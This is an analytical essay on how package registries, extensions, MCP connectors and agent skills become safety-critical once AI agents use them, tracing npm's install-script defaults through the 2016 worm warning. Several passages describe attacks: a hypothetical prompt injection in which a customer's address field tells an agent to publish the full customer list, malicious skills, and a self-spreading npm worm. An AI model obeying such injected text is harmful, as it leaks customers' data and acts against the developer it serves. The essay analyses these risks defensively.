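# How developer convenience tools become safety-critical infrastructure for AI agents

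## What these tools do and why agents depend on them

Developer convenience tools are programs and services that people built to save software developers effort, without a safety role in mind. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is a public store of reusable code. An extension adds third-party code to a browser or code editor. Two newer kinds of tool serve language models. A connector lets a model use an outside service or data source. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a model loads to do one kind of task.

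An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or using accounts. It works mostly with ordinary developer software. An agent repairing a program reads the same files, downloads from the same registry and signs in to the same services as the developer who assigned the work. It also uses the tools' default settings, including those chosen for the convenience of a person at a keyboard, even though the agent may run overnight.

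### What each tool may do on a machine

When a developer types `npm install` and a package's name, npm downloads that package, the packages it depends on, and theirs in turn. Some of them carry install scripts, code that runs on the user's machine during installation. Some packages need these scripts to build part of themselves on the machine where they will run. Deno's *Run npm lifecycle scripts*, a tutorial for a rival JavaScript system, gives a database library as an example. But an install script can run any command the user could run, and for most of npm's history npm ran these scripts without asking, even when they came from packages the developer had never heard of. GitHub, which runs npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", as The Hacker News reported in *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). They became opt-in with npm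 12 in July 2026, a change GitHub had described a month earlier in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The new default covers only installation, so once a program loads a package, the package's code still has whatever permissions the program has.

Browser extensions have narrower permissions. A Chrome extension's manifest file lists the browser functions and websites it needs, and some entries trigger a warning that the user has to accept, according to Chrome for Developers' *Declare permissions*. These permissions can still be very broad. Chrome for Developers' *Permissions list* shows that an extension requesting access to the browser's debugger triggers the warning "Read and change all your data on all websites".

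Code editors can have looser controls on extensions. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, an extension has the same permissions as the editor itself, so it can read and write files, use the network and start other programs. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* describes the main prompt users see, a dialog that since version 1.97 has asked whether they trust an outside publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. If the user agrees, that trust also covers the publishers of any extensions the new one depends on.

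Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. In MCP, the host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or an editor. The host runs a separate client for each connection to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data. Each tool has a name and a written description, which the model uses to choose among them. The MCP documentation calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and call a tool without the user naming it.

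A connector's permissions depend on where its server runs. A server on the user's computer has the permissions of the user's account, so it "can perform any file operations you can perform manually", according to the Model Context Protocol setup guide. With a remote server, the service at the other end sets the limits. Those in Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* are fairly strict. Every tool call runs with the permissions of the person who authorized the connection, and the audit trail records it under that person's name.

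Skills are the simplest of the four to make. A skill is a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, and any other files its author adds. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that skills load in stages. At startup, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that comes before any conversation. It reads the full SKILL.md file only when a task seems to call for it, and it can run a bundled script without reading it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents a further shortcut in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a marked line in the file make the program run a command and insert the output before the model sees the text.

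Installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges with little scrutiny, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A malicious skill can do damage through code, as a malicious package can, or through instructions in plain language, which package scanners aren't designed to look for.

### One task from start to finish

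Suppose a developer at a small online shop asks an agent to find out why some customers receive two invoices, fix the bug, and post a short explanation on the project's public page.

The agent first reads the code, the bug report and the skills stored in the project folder, using the developer's access to files. Teams share skills by committing them to the repository, so any colleague or outside contributor whose change was accepted may have written them. The bug report may also come from a stranger. The agent finds that the bug is in how the program compares dates and decides that a small date-handling package would fix it.

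An agent that needs a date package runs `npm install`, which installs third-party code consisting of the package and all its dependencies. Any install scripts the project allows run under the developer's account, and npm versions before 12 run all of them by default. These scripts can reach the developer's source code, saved passwords and access keys, whether or not the package needs them.

Next the agent has to find out how many customers the bug affected, so it queries the shop's database through an MCP server. The setup guide in the Model Context Protocol documentation shows how to install an MCP server, using one for file access as its example. The user pastes a few lines into a configuration file, telling the host to start the server with `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs packages from npm. The lines include the option `-y`, which confirms the installation in advance. A server installed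 this way comes from the package registry and is exposed to the registry's weaknesses. The example also names the package without a version number, so the user gets whatever the registry holds under that name when `npx` fetches it.

Once the server is running, the model writes a query, the host may ask the developer to approve it, and the server sends it to the database. The server process runs with the permissions of the developer's computer account, while the query runs with those of whatever database login the developer stored for it. If that login can delete records, so can the agent. The rows that come back contain text that customers typed.

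Posting the explanation takes another connector, to GitHub, where the project is hosted. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, cites the GitHub server as a case of overbroad access. Once the user grants blanket permission, the tools can read and write across private and public repositories, even though the job only requires one comment. A comment that quotes too much would publish private code or customer data through the developer's account.

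### Two senses of "safety-critical"

Engineers call a part safety-critical when its failure can cause serious harm. The tools in the invoice example qualify, even with no attacker involved. MCP's guide *Security best practices* lists bugs in legitimate local servers as a risk because they could destroy data beyond recovery. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, argue that with MCP the boundary between a model's factual errors and a security breach "dissolves". In the database step, for example, an agent with write access that invents a table name may empty the wrong table, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake only gives a wrong answer.

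A part is also safety-critical when the limits placed on an agent depend on it. Approval windows, permissions and logs do no harm themselves, but people's safety depends on them working. If an approval window fails to appear, or appears so often that nobody reads it, it no longer limits the agent.

MCP leaves most of the work of security and consent to the host. Under the architecture in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host "enforces security policies and consent requirements", while the leading design principle for servers is that they "should be extremely easy to build". This division makes sense because a few companies can build careful hosts and many people can then write small servers. But it also makes a dialog box in a desktop application a safety mechanism, and the standard does little to guarantee that the box is there. The current Model Context Protocol specification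 says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but by its own convention "must" has formal force only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The same page states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), formally recommended, but did not require, that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a tool call. Whoever builds the host therefore decides whether anyone sees a database query before it runs.

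The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data, which leaves investigators with little evidence after an accident. It also found that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or reach new data without new approval. This matters a good deal for convenience tools because they update themselves so readily. In this report, silent drift means a change in what a tool does, or where it connects, while its registered name stays the same.

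### When the user is an agent

These tools could already cause harm when only people used them. Agents change the risk in several ways, most obviously through speed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. A person who installs packages by hand has a chance to notice an odd name and stop, but during seven unattended hours a poor default can take effect many times before anyone looks.

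Agents also tend to hold broad permissions that stay in force between tasks. *Security best practices* describes access tokens (digital keys to a service) that cover files, databases and administration all at once, because the server listed every permission it could offer and the client requested them all. When a server gives no guidance on which permissions a task needs, the prescribed fallback is to request all of them. The guide explains that a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose, and that asking once reduces friction for the user. A human employee with such a token would probably use only a few of its permissions, but an agent can try any of them, and so can a thief who copies the token.

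People are reviewing fewer of the actions that agents take. Claude Code by default asked users before running a command or changing a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. By August 2026, the company had made automated approval the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that the automated mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. The 97% figure is limited evidence of inattention because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The comparison also comes from the company that sells the product. Still, if people were approving prompts without paying attention, the prompts protected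 them less than the designers hoped. Software now makes the approval decisions that users used to make, so an agent's limits depend partly on that software.

The last difference, which has no close parallel among human users, is that a language model may act on text that a developer would treat as data. The model receives a customer's database entry, the tool descriptions, the skill files and the developer's request in one stream of text, and it may take any of them as instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where an agent will read them. In the invoice example, a customer could fill in the address field with a sentence telling the assistant to include the full customer list in its public summary. If the model complies when the query returns that row, the GitHub connector publishes the list, even though every program involved has worked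 as its makers intended. Injected instructions can also come from sources other than a database. MCP's specification warns against trusting a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server, and the NSA notes that when one agent's output becomes another's input, an injected instruction can travel down the chain.

Unlike prompt injection, a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they chose to install. The attacker might publish a package under a plausible name, or take over the account of a maintainer trusted by thousands of people and send out a malicious update. Ordinary caution about strangers' files is little help, because the file comes from the usual place under the usual name. A malicious skill can combine both kinds of attack, since the user installs it willingly and it may then work entirely by prompt injection.

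### Who decided, when, and what changed it

Who chose each of these defaults, when and why, and what did they know about the risks? Did developers first consider safety before release, during growth, or after people had been hurt? Where a tool did become safer, what caused the change? Timing matters because of the installed base, the users and software that already depend on how a tool behaves. Turning off install scripts in an unused registry would affect nobody, but turning them off in npm stops every package that needs one from building until somebody approves it.

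The evidence on these questions is uneven. Theories from economics and the study of technology offer reasons why early choices last, but fitting npm's history after the fact doesn't show that a theory explains it. The best sources on what designers knew are the records they left at the time, such as proposals, specifications, changelogs and public arguments, but these omit any reasons nobody wrote down. Surveys and interviews can recover some of the missing motives, but the results depend on people's memories and on who agrees to answer. An incident report can establish that a harm happened and trace how, but not how often such harms occur. To estimate the rate, researchers scan whole registries, and their counts leave out whatever the scanners miss. Experiments on agents and people can isolate a cause, but usually in a simpler setting than a working developer's machine. Comparing a tool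 before and after its rules changed gives the most direct evidence on what changes the pattern, though attackers, users and the software itself usually change over the same period.

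## Theories of why early choices last and safety comes late

Several theories from economics, sociology and software design could explain why a loose default remains after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. Most came from studies of other subjects, such as typewriters and the space shuttle. They differ on whether the people in charge knew about the danger and, if they did, what kept them from acting.

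### How an early lead becomes lock-in

Economists speak of lock-in when people stay with a product or standard because others use it, even if everyone would be better off with a different one. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that couldn't jam were coming onto the market.

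David starts his explanation of why QWERTY won anyway with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers taught on QWERTY from the start. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. He names three conditions behind this result. The parts of the system, the keyboard and the typist's memory, had to fit together. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next. And the typists' investment in training was hard to undo. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, while trained typists couldn't easily relearn them, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

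The operator of a package registry is in a similar position to those manufacturers. It can change a default in one release, but thousands of package authors can't all rewrite the code that relies on the old behavior at once, so it is easier to leave the default alone.

The economist W. Brian Arthur put the argument in mathematical form, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose developers can choose between two tools for the same job. Tool A is worth 10 + 0.1n to a user when n other people use it. Tool B is safer but harder to set up, and is worth 8 + 0.15n. The n terms represent benefits that grow with the number of users, such as more packages and more colleagues who know the commands. If each tool has 40 other users, they are equally good. If each has more than 40, B is better.

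The first developer picks A because it is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8. The second also picks A, which is now worth 10.1, while B is still worth 8. A's lead grows with each new developer because B never gets its first users. Once a developer has 100 fellow users, A is worth 20. Each would get 23 if they all moved to B together, but nobody moves because a developer who moved alone would get only 8.

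The timing of a remedy greatly affects its cost. Suppose a sponsor pays developers just enough to choose B, and developers consider only each tool's current value. At the start, the first developer needs a payment of 2 and the next needs 1.85. After fourteen developers, newcomers choose B without payment, and the sponsor has spent about 14. If the sponsor waits until 101 developers use A, the first one to switch needs 12, and the sponsor has to pay 48 of them before the next can switch without loss. The total is then 294, about twenty times as much. Arthur similarly concluded that, after lock-in, a small government subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the winner.

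Arthur also considered a case in which half the users prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Users arrive in random order, and both technologies improve with use. At first each group picks its favorite. Eventually, by chance, one technology gets so far ahead that every new user chooses it, even those who would have preferred the other. Nobody could have predicted the winner from users' preferences alone, and the fact that it won isn't evidence that it was better.

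Arthur thinks that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, the users and their equipment have adapted to it. None of his formal models fits this case. One of his examples of it is the programming language FORTRAN. Install scripts that run without confirmation could fit the same pattern, since the default dates from a time when a person was usually at the keyboard, and it later applied to agents working overnight.

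### Whether lock-in leaves people with avoidable mistakes

The best-known critics of these ideas are the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices can last, but they think the literature treats three different claims as one. The first is that an early choice may last and do no harm. The second is that it may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. The third is that people may take or keep a worse option when a better one is known and available. They argue that only the third is a market failure, and they doubt that it is common.

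Their argument relies on foresight and ownership. If developers in the example know both formulas and expect more than 40 users, they can all pick B at the start. If a company owns B, it can pay the 14 units itself and recover the money later, when 101 users together get 303 more units from B than they would have from A. A bad choice persists only if somebody knows that B is better and still fails to profit from it.

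Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the QWERTY story in *The Fable of the Keys*, where they found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to its rival, the Dvorak layout of the 1930s. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path Dependence* that the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the technical problems of their settings. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

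QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that lock-in is costly. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how the layout won, which was through typing lessons from third parties. A standard can win by accident and still be usable. Puffert also replies that people in real cases usually have poor foresight, so they commit before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. But Arthur found that rational expectations can make lock-in worse, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the model. If everyone expects one technology to win, each person has a reason to choose it. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, *Coordination and Lock-In*, likewise concludes that competition between incompatible networks tends to produce a monopoly, after which newcomers often find the market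 too hard to enter.

Railways support the theory better than keyboards do. The British engineer George Stephenson built early modern railways to the gauge he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert reports that engineers have usually favored a broader gauge, yet more than half of the world's routes use Stephenson's because each new line had to connect with its neighbors.

A free public registry has no obvious price to raise later, so its owner can't easily recover the cost of a safer design in the way Liebowitz and Margolis suppose. But the owner of a default can change it for everyone at once, as GitHub did with npm 12, which Arthur's scattered users can't do. Users' failure to coordinate is therefore a poor explanation for how long npm's old default lasted. Better explanations are the packages that would stop working and the owner's own incentives. Arthur's model fits connectors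 more closely, because hosts and servers from many companies have to follow the same standard before it is much use to anyone.

### What people could have known

Liebowitz and Margolis would excuse a choice that was sensible given what people knew at the time, so much depends on what designers could have known. The usual starting point is Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980), which describes a "dilemma of control". A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows which harms to guard against. Once the harms are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (Collingridge, quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016). In the example of the two tools, a sponsor could have secured the safer one for 14 at the start, when nobody could know how much B would improve with use, but the price had risen to 294 by the time everyone knew.

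According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, a technology's effects become evident only after people have built it into products and spread it through social and economic life. Collingridge therefore had little hope for better forecasts and recommended decisions that people can later reverse. A registry following this advice might have told package authors from the start that install scripts could become opt-in, so that fewer came to depend on scripts running by default.

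The dilemma is a weaker excuse when a hazard is obvious from the start. Any programmer can see that code which runs during installation might delete files. It is much harder to foresee that millions of people will install the code, or that software agents will do some of the installing. A designer may understand the hazard but badly misjudge its scale, and npm's 2016 statement on install scripts is an obvious place to look for evidence of this.

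Sociologists have added a reason why people overlook a system's importance even as it grows. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), Star and Ruhleder studied software for about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. They conducted interviews and observations at 25 laboratories over three years. Most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most hadn't signed on, and many used the early Web instead. Star and Ruhleder concluded that infrastructure is a relationship between a system and its users. They argued that it is useful to ask "when" something is infrastructure, because a system becomes infrastructure when a group's routine work comes to depend on it.

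*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) lists eight features of infrastructure. Among them, users take it for granted, it inherits the strengths and limits of the installed base beneath it, and it becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. For convenience tools, this means that nobody may ever decide to make a package registry safety-critical, because developers come to depend on it one project at a time and no single step calls for a safety review. Star's *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999) adds a ninth feature, which is that infrastructure is repaired piece by piece because nobody is in charge of the whole.

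Star and Ruhleder include the idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down as part of their definition, and their study doesn't test it. They also say that this depends on the person, since a cook thinks about the water supply only when it fails, while a plumber works on the pipes every day. By the same reasoning, the people who maintain a registry may see a danger years before its users do. The theory therefore leads us to expect neglect by users and funders, even if maintainers are well informed.

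### Who pays, and what comes to seem normal

Maintainers who see a danger may have little reason to remove it. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) argued that insecurity is due "at least as much" to perverse incentives as to missing technical measures. He explained this with ideas from microeconomics, including network externalities and asymmetric information. With a network externality, as in Arthur's model, each new user makes a product more valuable to the others. An early lead is then worth so much that a company competing for users has good reason to put convenience first. With asymmetric information, one side of a deal knows more than the other. If developers can't tell a safe tool from an unsafe one, a maker gains little by building the safe one.

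Suppose that asking developers before running each install script would cost a registry $1 million a year in support and lost users, but would prevent $5 million a year in theft, mostly from developers and their customers. If only $200,000 of the theft losses fall on the registry, even well-informed and careful staff will keep the old default, leaving everyone together $4 million a year worse off.

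This theory fits almost any delay too easily, because an analyst can usually find someone other than the owner who bore the losses. A fair test needs a case in which a regulator or a large customer shifted the losses back onto the owner. If the theory is right, protections should follow even without a new disaster. Volunteer projects need separate treatment, because their maintainers do the safety work unpaid while other people benefit.

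People sometimes accept a risk without having worked out that others will bear the harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she drew on NASA's documents to reject the accepted account that managers under pressure had knowingly overridden their engineers. The O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets, had given trouble on earlier flights. Engineers investigated and made repairs, including adding a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. The repairs seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Each review started from the conclusion of the one before, so the standard slipped a long way without anyone deciding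 to lower it. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

Anderson and Vaughan would both expect early warnings in a tool's records, but of different kinds. If Anderson is right, the records should show that designers understood the danger and treated it as mainly the user's problem. If Vaughan's account fits better, they should show a series of reasonable-looking reviews in which reviewers grow more tolerant of the same fault. The two also differ on near misses. In Vaughan's NASA case, each safe return made the seals seem less worrying, whereas on Anderson's reasoning, a near miss that cost the owner money should lead to a repair.

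Applying Vaughan's theory to software takes some care. NASA held formal reviews and kept the records, while the few volunteers who run a package manager may hold no reviews. The Claude Code users who approved nearly every permission prompt are not a clear example either. Their habit may well be dangerous, but Vaughan described how an organization officially came to accept a risk.

### Simple tools and forgotten tools

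The Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel gave a different explanation in *The Rise of Worse is Better*, arguing that weak early designs help some tools succeed. He wanted to know why Unix and C had spread so much further than Lisp, and he compared two styles of design. In the "right thing" style, a program must be simple, correct and consistent, and a simple interface matters more than a simple implementation. In the "worse is better" style, a simple implementation comes first, and the designer gives up some correctness and consistency to get it. Such a program spreads quickly because it is easy to move to new machines. Its users learn to expect less, and improvements come after it is already widely used.

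Gabriel called his portrait of this style a caricature and thought the style was bad, but he credited it with "better survival characteristics", according to WordDisk's *Worse is better*. He later attacked his own essay under a pseudonym in *Worse is Better is Worse*, which calls the original's publication "dangerously wrong". He based the theory on a few examples and didn't settle on a view of it. Still, MCP's emphasis on servers that are easy to build is close to the style he described, and if he was right, that emphasis helped MCP spread.

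Anyone who tests that idea on successes such as npm, Chrome and Visual Studio Code runs into survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. Suppose that 20 tools out of 1,000 become critical, and that 18 of those 20 began with loose defaults, as did 882 of the 980 forgotten tools. The share is 90% in both groups, so loose defaults don't explain which tools became critical, though someone who looked only at the 20 might conclude that they did. Arthur expected the past to hold a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that might have been as good as the winners. David conceded that the story of QWERTY couldn't establish how much of the world works the same way.

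The bias also affects the study of harm. A loose default that hurt nobody leaves no incident report, and neither does a danger that a designer removed before release. Vaughan chose to study the Challenger because it exploded, and other organizations have surely accepted risks in the same way without an accident. Studying failed tools partly corrects the bias, when their records survive. ChatGPT plugins, which few people adopted, are one case to compare with the successes.

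The forgotten tools also provide the best defense of designers who put safety off. Most tools never become important, so carefully protecting all of them would mostly waste effort. Suppose protection takes 1 unit of work at launch and 20 units after a tool has become important, roughly the ratio in the earlier example. If the tool has less than a 5% chance of becoming important, waiting takes less work on average. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no error in that choice, even for the rare tool that later caused trouble, and the argument seems right for a hobbyist's weekend project.

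The case for waiting gets weaker once other people's losses are counted. If an important tool also does 80 units of harm to its users before the protection arrives, the total loss from waiting is 100 units, and waiting makes sense only if the tool has less than a 1% chance of becoming important. A designer who doesn't bear that harm will go on using the 5% figure, which is the problem Anderson described. The odds also change over time. A choice that was reasonable for an unknown tool needs another look when the tool has a million users, and a company that releases a standard hoping a whole industry will adopt it can't assume a hobbyist's low odds, even on the first day. Finally, some precautions take almost no effort. Reserving the right to change a default, for example, takes one sentence in the documentation.

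### What the evidence should show if each theory is right

The theories give different answers to questions that design records, incident reports and before-and-after comparisons can address.

| Theory | Did designers know of the danger? | What brings change? | Who bears the cost of delay? | Does delay grow with the installed base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Perhaps; knowing is not enough | A joint move, or an owner who moves everyone | All users | Yes |
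| Dilemma of control | No, or they misjudged its scale | Visible harm | People who adopted before the harm was clear | Yes |
| Unnoticed infrastructure | Maintainers often did; users did not | A breakdown | Users who had not noticed their dependence | Yes, because new parts inherit old limits |
| Misplaced costs | Yes | Losses that fall on the owner | Mostly people other than the owner | Only if the cost of changing outgrows the owner's losses |
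| Normalization of deviance | Yes, and they judged it acceptable | A disaster too large to explain away | Victims of the eventual failure | It grows with uneventful years |
| Worse is better | Often, but simplicity came first | Demand for improvement after the tool has spread | Early users, who put up with the flaws | No; success should pay for repairs |
| Rational deferral | Yes, but they expected the tool to stay small | Growth in use | Users during the period of growth | No; protection should arrive with growth |

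A written warning that predates the first attack would be evidence against simple ignorance, but deciding between Anderson's and Vaughan's theories would also require the reasons people gave when they set the warning aside. If owners regularly tightened their defaults after a warning but before any disaster, that would be evidence against both the breakdown and normalization theories. If they did so after a new law or a large customer's demand, that would favor Anderson's theory.

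The installed-base theory is harder to test. One could measure the time from the first public warning to the change in the default and compare it across tools with different numbers of users. But widely used tools also attract more attackers and have more money for repairs, and both could shorten the delay. They also tend to be older, so the effect of having many users is hard to separate from the effect of many years without incident. Only a handful of registries, browsers and editors are large enough to compare, so one unusual company could change the result.

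## Design records of package registries

npm's install scripts are a good test of these theories because npm's successive owners put their reasons in writing. They defended the default in 2016, rejected a proposal to change it in 2021 and changed it in 2026. PyPI's maintainers faced related dangers, but they worked for a nonprofit foundation and relied heavily on volunteers.

### A tool for four or five people

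Isaac Schlueter started npm in 2009, when he was a front-end engineer at Yahoo. He had joined a small group of programmers trying out Node.js, a new system for running JavaScript outside the browser. The group was writing interesting programs but had trouble sharing them, he recalls in *My First npm Publish* (2017). He had been using a short script to try other people's code, so he rewrote it as a Node program. The first really usable version came early in 2010, he said in Increment's *Interview with Isaac Z. Schlueter, CEO of npm* (2017).

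The first registry was a file of links that Schlueter had gathered from a mailing list and a wiki. To keep it up to date, he would have had to add every package himself, a kind of chore he compared to torture. He also believed that no one person should slow the community's growth. He wanted a web service where people could publish for themselves, and another programmer, Mikeal Rogers, built one. At first it had no logins, so anyone could overwrite anyone else's package, and users relied on an honor system. Schlueter writes that only four or five people knew the registry existed, and that it had logins before anyone could take advantage.

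Schlueter therefore chose open publishing deliberately and gave a reason for it, but neither of his accounts mentions install scripts. npm's staff gave a reason for those in *Package install scripts vulnerability* (2016), writing that scripts had been a feature "since the very beginning" and that package authors used them to set up configuration and compile code. According to *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016), a post by the security company Snyk, practically all other package managers also let a package run its own code during installation. Schlueter may simply have followed common practice and so never had an argument to write down.

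The logins show how easily a registry can close a gap when it has five users. Asking users before running each install script would also have taken little effort in 2010, but it would have protected only a few enthusiasts, mostly from one another.

npm had rivals. Schlueter credited its success to persistence rather than good code, in remarks quoted in *Isaac Schlueter on why npm worked out*. There were "cuter" package managers, he said, but their owners wouldn't put up with the constant stream of bugs. The cloud company Joyent hired him because of npm, though not specifically to work on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *How a vacuum cleaner salesman became the new king of Node.js* (2012). By the end of 2013 npm had about a million active users and was running on borrowed servers, with serious outages. Schlueter thought donations could never keep up with costs that grew exponentially, so in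 2014 he founded a company, npm, Inc., and raised venture capital.

From then on, the default was controlled by a company that offered its public registry for free and sold private packages to businesses. Schlueter told Increment that a new community needs something to attract people, and that until 2016 npm had put the wishes of publishers ahead of the effects on downstream users. He was talking about left-pad, a tiny package whose author removed it in March 2016, which broke many programs that used it. But install scripts involve the same tradeoff, since they save work for the author and create a risk for everyone who installs the package.

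### The warning of January 2016

In *npm hydra worm disclosure*, the programmer Sam Saccone described how a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could spread from one malicious package across most of the registry. The worm needed only ordinary features of npm. Projects usually accepted newer bug-fix versions of their dependencies automatically, npm kept developers logged in until they chose to log out, and nearly everyone who used Node downloaded from the same registry.

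The attacker first persuades one package author to install an infected package. Its install script publishes a new package containing the worm from the author's account. It then adds that package as a dependency to the author's other packages and publishes each as a small bug fix. The next time someone installs a project that depends on one of these packages, they get the infected version. If they also own packages and are logged in, the worm repeats the process with theirs.

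Saccone's example was PhoneGap, a toolkit for building mobile apps. It had 463 direct and indirect dependencies, and 276 accounts could publish new versions of them, so an attacker needed to fool only one of 276 people. If each had a 1% chance of installing an infected package in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99²⁷⁶, or about 94%.

He asked npm to make login tokens expire, to tell users to log out, and to require two-factor login (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) for publishing. He advised users to freeze the versions they depended on or to install with scripts turned off, but he did not ask npm to turn scripts off for everyone.

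Saccone sent npm his report and a working demonstration on January 4, 2016. According to his timeline, npm responded on January 7 and confirmed a day later that the behavior "works as intended" and that it did not intend to fix it at the moment. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about software flaws, made the matter public in late March as Vulnerability Note VU#319816, *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016). The center scored the basic severity at 6 out of 10 and wrote that it knew of no practical solution.

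### npm's case for leaving scripts on

npm set out its position in a statement to CERT/CC and in its own blog post. It considered install scripts intrinsic to npm and to many other package managers. It had made a decision "balancing security against utility", and it believed that the usefulness of scripts outweighed the risk of worms. Anything short of disabling them would become a cat-and-mouse game in which npm tried to predict what each script would do. The company compared this to the halting problem, a famous result in computer science, which is that no program can work out for every other program whether it will ever stop. Disabling scripts would also leave a large gap, because a malicious package could still do its damage later, when a program loaded it.

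npm planned to rely on a fast response. It monitored how often people published, so it expected a spreading worm to set off alarms, and it could then halt all publishing without stopping installation. Staff could remove the infected versions and restore the last good ones. Checking each package by hand, as mobile app stores do, would be "prohibitively expensive", npm wrote. Automatic scanning and two-factor login for the public registry were in progress but not ready. In the meantime, users who disliked the default could turn off scripts with a single setting. The company promised to keep evaluating the tradeoff.

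Some of this was right, especially the point about code that runs later. But the comparison with the halting problem was a poor answer to Saccone, because a registry can expire tokens after an hour and require two factors to publish without predicting what a script will do. npm accepted two-factor publishing in principle and added optional two-factor login in 2017. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that tokens that skip the second factor would no longer be able to publish directly from about January 2027, eleven years after Saccone's report.

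The blog post also says, "The implications of this feature were clear from the start." This is fairly weak evidence of what npm knew in 2010, because the company wrote it six years later while under criticism, and a deliberate tradeoff sounds better than an oversight. By 2016, however, npm had a step-by-step description and a working demonstration, so the statement is strong evidence of what it knew then. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread in much the same way.

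npm knew that a worm was possible, but its confidence in its alarms and its ability to halt publishing suggests that it thought it could contain an outbreak. The designers may have underestimated the scale of the danger, which would be consistent with Collingridge's theory.

### What critics wanted instead

InfoQ's *NPM Worm Vulnerability Disclosed* called npm's response "rather weak" and noted that people had known about the problem since npm's first release. Snyk was more sympathetic and considered the problem an insecure default rather than a vulnerability. It thought npm was at greater risk than other package managers mainly because its projects had so many indirect dependencies. Snyk asked npm to email a package's collaborators about each new version, require credentials for publishing, and limit what install scripts could do.

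In the most detailed reply, *Defeating the npm worm*, David Bruant (2016) called the insecure default "irresponsible". He argued that most people never change a default, and that those who join later will have missed the blog posts telling them to. He also noted that a worm could evade npm's planned monitoring for unusual publishing by publishing no more often than its victims normally did.

Bruant favored keeping most of the defaults that made the worm possible. Automatic bug-fix updates deliver security patches, so turning them off would create a different danger, and logging in every time would be a nuisance. He also wanted scripts to keep running, because developers who needed them would otherwise run them by hand without reading them. But he objected to the scripts' access to the whole computer. He built a prototype that confined them to the project's folder and stopped them from editing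 the project's list of dependencies. He suggested that npm offer this as an optional safe mode, spend about a year finding out which packages broke, and then make it the default.

Bruant quotes Forrest Norvell of npm, who had described the script problem in a team meeting as "just a cost of doing business with user-contributed content". The 2016 documents fit Anderson's account better than Vaughan's, although the remark resembles the acceptance of risk that Vaughan found at NASA. Vaughan described a series of reviews that grew more tolerant of a fault, whereas npm's position seems to have been the same throughout. npm understood the danger, valued the convenience, and left users to protect themselves. The documents don't show that money was the reason, and npm's staff may have believed that users were better off with scripts on.

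In the same week that CERT published its note, the removal of left-pad from npm immediately broke people's software. npm soon stopped authors from removing packages more than 24 hours after publishing them. The worm was still hypothetical and led to no comparable rule change.

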